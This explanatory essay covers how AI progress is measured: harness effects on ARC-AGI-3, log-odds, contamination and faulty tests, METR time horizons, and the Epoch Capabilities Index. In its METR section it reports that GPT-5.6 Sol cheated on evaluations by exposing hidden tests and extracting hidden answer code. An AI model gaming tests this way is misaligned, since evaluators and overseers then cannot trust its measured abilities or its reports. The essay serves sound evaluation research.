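GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day that it scored 62.7%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what information carries over between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries over only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and summarises the record when it gets too long.

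OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the benchmark's official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

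The harness affects Astra's score more than how long Astra reasons. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, but 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also corrected a widely repeated comparison, which had appeared in its own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

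None of this makes the 99.9% illegitimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost. The Provider Adapter score probably better shows what Astra can do in a product that uses these features. The Standard score is the right one for a trend across models, because the earlier points came from that harness.

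ARC Prize itself expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games, but on the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world is much more open-ended.

### How percentages hide progress

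A benchmark score can stay near zero while ability improves. Suppose a system's ability, on the Rasch model's scale, starts five units below the difficulty of every question on a test and rises by one unit a year. Its yearly scores would be 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27% and 50%. A straight line through the first two would predict 6% for the final year. Anyone watching the percentages would see years of failure followed by a sudden breakthrough, even though ability rose steadily.

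When scores approach 100%, continued improvement looks like a plateau, and developers tend to switch to harder tests, which ends the series of comparable scores. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the benchmarks in the launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released by November 2026. They included new tests such as Agents' Last Exam and updated versions of older ones, but not ARC-AGI, FrontierMath, SWE-bench, MATH or MMLU.

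Log-odds, which are zero at a score of 50%, stretch out both ends of the scale. The table converts the scores on ARC-AGI-2.

| Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (ordinary language models) | 0% | undefined |
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.5 |
| December 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 37.6% | −0.5 |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | +1.7 |
| July 2026 (Claude Opus 5) | 90.4% | +2.2 |

From May 2025 to February 2026, the log-odds rose by 5.2, which means the odds of solving a task became about 180 times better. The rise from May to December was smaller than the rise from December to February in percentage points (35 against 47) but larger in log-odds (3.0 against 2.2), though it took about three times as long. Converting to log-odds gives early progress more weight and makes the slow progress after February look slightly less flat.

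Converting scores to log-odds does not make the early scores precise, however. A score of 0% has no log-odds. On a test of 100 questions, going from 3 correct answers to 4 adds 0.30 units, while going from 50 to 51 adds only 0.04, so a single lucky guess at low scores can look like real progress. The conversion also assumes that a perfect system would score 100%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, so the log-odds level off at 2.9 as systems improve.

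The ARC-AGI-3 score partly measures how efficiently a player acts. It is therefore not a share of correct answers, and its log-odds would not have the meaning they have in the Rasch model. A forecaster also cannot compare +1.7 on ARC-AGI-2 with +1.7 on another benchmark. Indices that combine many benchmarks try to solve this second problem.

Log-odds would not have rescued the MATH forecasts either, because they failed on one jump that a different scale would not have predicted. In log-odds, the forecasters' path from 6.9% in 2021 to 52% in 2025 is already fairly close to a straight line, with gains of between 0.5 and 0.9 units a year, so they had in effect allowed for the floor. They underestimated the speed. The actual score gained 2.6 units in the first year, almost as much as they expected in four. The following year it gained 0.8, close to the pace they had predicted.

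### When scores rise faster than ability

Some of the improvement in benchmark scores doesn't reflect better general ability. It can come from contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into training data. Keeping questions secret reduces this risk. ARC Prize, for example, bases its headline scores on games it has not published. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on those games and 13.3% on the public ones. The gap doesn't prove contamination, since the public games may just be easier.

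Developers can also train a model specifically for a test without showing it the answers. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. This was within the rules, since those tasks exist for training. But no one has reported similar training for GPT-4o, so part of the jump from 5% to 76% may reflect practice with the format.

Steinhardt's contest had rules to limit such effects, and they changed the result considerably. The 2023 OpenAI paper that reported 69.6% on MATH also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but Steinhardt excluded it because it used training data the rules did not allow. Soon after the deadline, another group reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that runs code. The rules excluded this too, because a program can solve some competition problems by trying every possible answer. All three scores come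 from systems based on GPT-4, so a forecaster who combined them in one series would mistake what was mostly a difference in rules for rapid progress.

Faulty questions usually hold scores down at first. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real software problems. A model has to change a program's code to fix a reported fault, and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 16% of the whole benchmark.

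On some of these problems, a model that writes a correct repair will still fail unless its code happens to match what the tests expect, while a model that remembers the original programmers' repair will pass. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score near the top of the scale could come from better memory instead of better programming. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

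Correcting faulty questions can make scores rise too. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original problems that are difficult even for mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a second version with 43 problems, published in June 2026 after Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September, rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

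The corrections can explain only a little of that rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved about 9% of the sound ones. Contamination is harder to rule out, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. But most of the improvement is probably real, and Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

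## METR's time horizon

Percentage scores can't go above 100%, and when developers move to a harder test, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. In March 2025 METR proposed a measure meant to avoid both problems in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

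The trend in these results has become the best-known exponential in AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down, and AI companies competing for higher scores. Time horizons have since grown faster than the original trend of doubling every seven months. But by early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, which made their horizons much harder to estimate.

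### Timing people and models

The original tasks came from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Time people need | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | single steps in a developer's work, such as picking out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | varied software tasks, such as writing a script to convert data files (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | difficult research engineering in machine learning |

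METR wrote the very short SWAA tasks so that it could measure models from before 2023, which could rarely complete anything longer.

METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

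This procedure ignores failed attempts, and on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would probably need longer than that to finish it, so leaving the attempt out can make the task look shorter than it is. In a note on the measure's limitations that METR published in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors defends the choice, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that accounting for failures would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

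Each model attempts each task about eight times, using software that gives it tools. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

### From success rates to a doubling time

METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

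This closely resembles an item response model in which log h is ability and log t is difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on how long humans take to do a task instead of inferring it from which models succeed, so it can rate a task before any model has attempted it.

Suppose a model has a 60-minute horizon and β is 1. The formula simplifies to p = 60/(60 + t), with t in minutes. The model succeeds on 60/75 = 80% of 15-minute tasks and 60/300 = 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In general, the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), so a smaller β, which means a shallower curve, widens the gap. If β were 0.6, a model with the same 60-minute horizon would have an 80% horizon of about six minutes.

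The last step is an ordinary linear regression of log h on the models' release dates, and its slope gives the doubling time. For frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. Those two points imply 11.7 doublings in just over six years, or one every 193 days, so the result doesn't depend much on the regression.

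The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so a suite with many tasks that are easy for AI will raise the estimates for all models. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up, but its slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same.

An error in estimated task times changes the slope of the trend if it varies with task length. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The likely reason is that the people who estimated the SWE-bench times set them too low for the easiest problems, which made the horizons of weaker models too short and exaggerated the growth since then.

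Choosing a 50% success rate made little difference to the trend. At 80%, horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days.

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of human work. Their central estimate was that AI models would reach it in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued, models would probably reach it in 2027, though they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models. They warned that the interval left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work.

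### A new task list and a corrected formula

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mainly because some descriptions were confusing, some scoring programs had errors and some tasks were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had evaluated.

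| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The full trend didn't change, but progress since 2023 looked faster. The full trend still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. The models were mostly the same, so the difference came largely from the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

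This greatly affects forecasts, because a time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

Some of the apparent acceleration may also come from how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a flexible curve to test this assumption on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

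The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 60 minutes in February 2025. Growth didn't slow afterwards, so the stretch can't explain the later growth. The estimates rose about twelvefold over the following year, to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every 97 days, though the figure for Opus 4.6 is much less certain than the earlier ones.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting program, which had penalised steep slopes and so made all the curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, this moved the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. After the correction, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes.

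On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder reported the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours". Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours three months earlier, so a lower bound of 16 hours is compatible with either slower growth than before or much faster growth.

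### Running out of hard tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. When a model solves most of these, the data give only a weak upper bound on its horizon.

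Lee (2026) reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so the interval was partly an extrapolation to longer tasks, even before anyone extended the trend in time.

The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. In its analysis, 80% of individual human times fell within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. With errors this large, METR has likely overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks it lists as longest. This probably inflates the horizons of the best models.

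Failures on very short tasks can also inflate the estimate. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail these tasks, but models occasionally do. Fitting the curve to a few such failures makes all of it shallower, which moves the 50% point toward longer task lengths, where few tasks constrain it. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

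Other reasonable choices also lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min |

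The adjustment for errors is rough. METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The added noise had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others.

Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon much more than most other models', which fell by no more than 10%, if at all. This raised a suspicion that Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks in training. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, which includes a task that Opus 4.6 completed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's preferred explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, the kind of task that makes up RE-Bench. If so, a handful of tasks of one type added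 almost five hours to its horizon.

The estimates also depend on how METR scores cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, under an agreement that let OpenAI review and approve the published summary. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software. In one case the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

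Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 80% if the cheats count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 67% if the evaluator discards them. These tasks are well within the model's horizon if cheats count as successes, but beyond it if they count as failures. None of the three choices is obviously right, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Some cheating probably also goes undetected. METR concluded that its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

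### The November 2026 update and the original forecast

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Models did worse on the tasks that required judgement.

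*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is about 110 days, between the rates METR found in January for models since 2023 and since 2024. Faisal and Newsroom America both give the original chart's doubling time as about four months, which makes the update look like a small change, but the 2025 paper's figure was seven months.

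These results allow a rough out-of-sample test of the original trend. Doubling every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would put the best horizon at about 5 hours in February 2026 and 10 hours in September.

| Model | Released | Original trend | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5 h | 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 h | about 40 h |

Astra's estimate is four times the forecast, and the original trend would not have reached 40 hours until October 2027. The comparison favors that trend, because o3 was already above the fitted line. However, Astra's figure is rounded and comes from a different set of tasks. Opus 4.6 alone would be weak evidence, because one of the estimates in METR's reanalysis, 5 hours 20 minutes, is close to the trend.

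The original forecast was therefore probably too slow. Kwa and colleagues had included a faster alternative in the same paper, having noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend and that growth might have sped up in 2024. They gave the longer trend more weight because it rested on more models, which was reasonable at the time. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about April 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in about November 2027 if it returned to doubling every 207 days, both well before mid-2029.

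Uncertainty about human times seems unlikely to overturn the finding of rapid growth. When the blogger ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty in the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. If researchers overestimated the lengths of long tasks that nobody timed, that would make growth look faster than it is.

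### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long a model works on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task's length can also be less than the total work in it. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems could go to a thousand different people. METR describes a typical long task as more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

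The person in the definition is also new to the job. When METR tested people on a small set of problems from its own software, contractors with no previous knowledge of the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. On those problems, eight hours of contractor work would take someone who knows the code between about half an hour and an hour and a half.

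Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found fairly similar horizons for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived images poorly. In its note, METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Horizons grew exponentially in other domains too, but a horizon measured on software doesn't apply to them.

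Within software, human time is still only a rough guide to difficulty. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model is working. At a given length, models did worse on messier tasks, although their success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy ones. OpenAI also found that the price of freelance software jobs, which ought to reflect how long they take, didn't correlate with a model's success rate, and the METR author still didn't know why.

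Many employers would not delegate work to a system that fails half the time. Some tasks, especially those where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't measure time horizons at such high success rates. For a 99% horizon, it would need around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model could score no higher than 98%.

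Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work a company can automate. A better model may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

For horizons of months or years, the definition becomes unclear. Most projects of that length involve other people, while METR's original tasks are self-contained. A three-year horizon might mean that a model can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. The METR author argues that there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involve working back and forth with a person.

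### How small gains per step become long horizons

A time horizon can double even when a model seems only slightly better at each part of a task. The philosopher Toby Ord explained one way this could happen in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

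S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. A model with a 60-minute horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It fails about 1.15% of the time per minute. To reach a two-hour horizon, it only has to cut that to 0.58%.

Time horizons are much shorter when higher reliability is required. In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. The AI model with a one-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of only 52 seconds.

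Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, counting steps instead of minutes. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't correct its mistakes, the longest task it has a 50% chance of completing is ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
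| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, which probably wouldn't show up on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. Diminishing gains on short tests can therefore accompany exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can finish.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why horizons have doubled so regularly. For the horizon to double every seven months, the error rate per step has to halve every seven months, which is also an exponential trend. The model only converts one trend into the other, so a forecaster still needs a reason to expect errors to keep falling at that pace.

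METR's data also depart from a constant failure rate. Ord's formula predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be a third of its 50% horizon, but in the 2025 paper it was a quarter to a sixth, so success falls more gradually with task length than the formula predicts. One reason is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for a model. METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours at the time. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If failures occurred at random at the same rate in every task, only a few per cent of tasks would have had all successes or all failures in six attempts.

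Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate per step stays constant. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then repeatedly named some of the words and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task required only looking up numbers and adding them, with no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models stayed accurate for many more rounds, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on the first round.

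Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When the researchers edited the record of earlier answers to include more mistakes, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Making a model larger didn't remove this effect, but training it to reason before answering largely did. Such training could therefore lengthen horizons considerably without changing single-step accuracy much.

Models can also lengthen their horizons by recovering from mistakes, which the simple formula rules out. An agent that notices an error and tries something else can finish a long task even if its error rate per step has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts and found that 12 of 31 by a version of GPT-4 involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The comparison is not exact, because o1 solved more tasks and so its failures were on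 harder ones.

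## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the choice of scale

METR can measure time horizons only on tasks for which it knows how long people take. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by Epoch AI, doesn't need that information because it combines scores from dozens of existing benchmarks into one number per model. Since 2024 the best ECI score has risen in nearly a straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially. Yet the two measures rank models in largely the same order. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, and researchers have no agreed way to choose one.

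### Joining the benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula. This is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a slightly better model then gets many more of them right.

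Suppose α is 1. A model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, since σ(2) = 0.88, and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it. The two models are therefore 3 units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

The formula can also compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%. On a hard benchmark, also with a slope of 1, the newer model scores 27% and the latest one 88%. Each model is 3 units above the one before it, so the latest is 6 units above the old one. The easy benchmark alone could not have measured this gap well, because the latest model would score over 99% on it.

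Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their software looks for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduce these scores. It uses no release dates or compute figures, so the method does not build in a trend over time.

The scores cannot determine where zero is or how big a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, the pronoun test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units is about 24 index points. Because the zero is arbitrary, these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than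 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23 °C is not 15% hotter than 20 °C.

A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code.

### The series since GPT-4

The table shows some of the models that held the highest score when they came out, from data that Epoch AI published in 2026.

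| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
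| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

In September 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167.

The best score hardly moved in the first year, and GPT-4 led for about that long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed 17 times, with each leader typically staying on top for about seven weeks. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

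In an earlier analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The faster rate has since passed a short out-of-sample test. Extending it from GPT-5.2 Pro gives 162.5 for the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, exactly what that model scored, and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167.

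The slower rate before 2024 is much less certain. To estimate it, Epoch extended the series back to December 2021, and it warns that scores from before 2023 are unreliable. In Epoch's table for that analysis, Google's GLaM, from December 2021, scores 109, with an interval from 89 to 116. Going from 109 to GPT-4 Turbo's 127 in April 2024 is a rise of about 8 points a year. If GLaM's true score were 89, the rise would be about 16 points a year and there would be no speed-up. But GLaM is one of several early models, and most of their scores would have to be too high for the speed-up to disappear.

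### The forecast for October 2028

On the paper's original scale, Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended this trend three years and projected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028.

A capability of 4.4 means little by itself, so they translated it into a time horizon. They took models that METR had also evaluated, used about 60% of them to fit a line, and checked it on the rest. With the horizon in minutes, the line is

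horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. The forecast horizon for October 2028 was 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The exponential makes the result sensitive to small errors in capability. A capability of exactly 4.4 gives about 115,000 minutes, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Raising the capability to 4.5 increases the 11 weeks to 17. The published figure is therefore probably in 168-hour weeks, and a reader who assumed 40-hour weeks would understate the forecast by a factor of four.

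After three years, the slowest and fastest rates in the interval give capabilities 0.66 units apart, which the formula converts to an elevenfold difference in horizon. The published interval for the horizon is about that wide, so it seems to include little besides uncertainty about the trend's slope. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive and note that the trend could slow.

### One set of results, two pictures

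The formula also explains how the index can rise in a straight line while METR's horizons rise exponentially. The next table compares the two, and its last column gives the index points gained per doubling of the horizon since the previous row.

| Model | ECI | 50% horizon | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 3.5 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 min | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 293 min | 3.6 |
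| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 719 min | 3.9 |

Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a little under 4 index points, so linear growth in the index means exponential growth in the horizon. If the index keeps gaining 14 points a year, the horizon will double between three and four times a year.

These four models fit unusually well. GPT-5 has the same index score as Opus 4.5, but METR's January estimate of GPT-5's horizon was only 214 minutes. Across all the models they compared, Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Some correlation is expected, because any two measures that rise over time will correlate. Still, the index did better than most single benchmarks, whose median R² was 0.62.

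A forecaster who extends a straight line through the index and one who extends an exponential through the horizons will make similar predictions about which tasks models can do next year. But the first may describe the year's change as steady progress and the second as a tenfold increase.

### Order without distance

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that neither description is right, because neither scale measures capability itself.

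Researchers need an interval scale to say that progress is steady or speeding up. Celsius is one such scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. They also need a true zero to say that progress is exponential.

Benchmark results reliably rank AI models, but they don't reliably show how much better one model is than another. If Ann gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and Ben gets 4, Ann is probably better at maths. But she isn't necessarily 50% better, and the gap in ability between them isn't necessarily twice the gap between Ben and someone who got 3. To draw either conclusion, an examiner would need to know that each extra mark represents the same increase in mathematical ability, which can't be learned from any test result.

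The distances between scores on the index depend on the choice of a logistic curve. On this curve, a rise in benchmark score from 27% to 50% is the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. If scores instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first gain would be more than three times as large as the second. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried both versions, which fitted the data about equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868).

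He considers this a fairly minor problem, since most reasonable curves would give the same broad picture. His more serious objection is that the method assumes the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only by being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, and any scale that preserves the order fits equally well.

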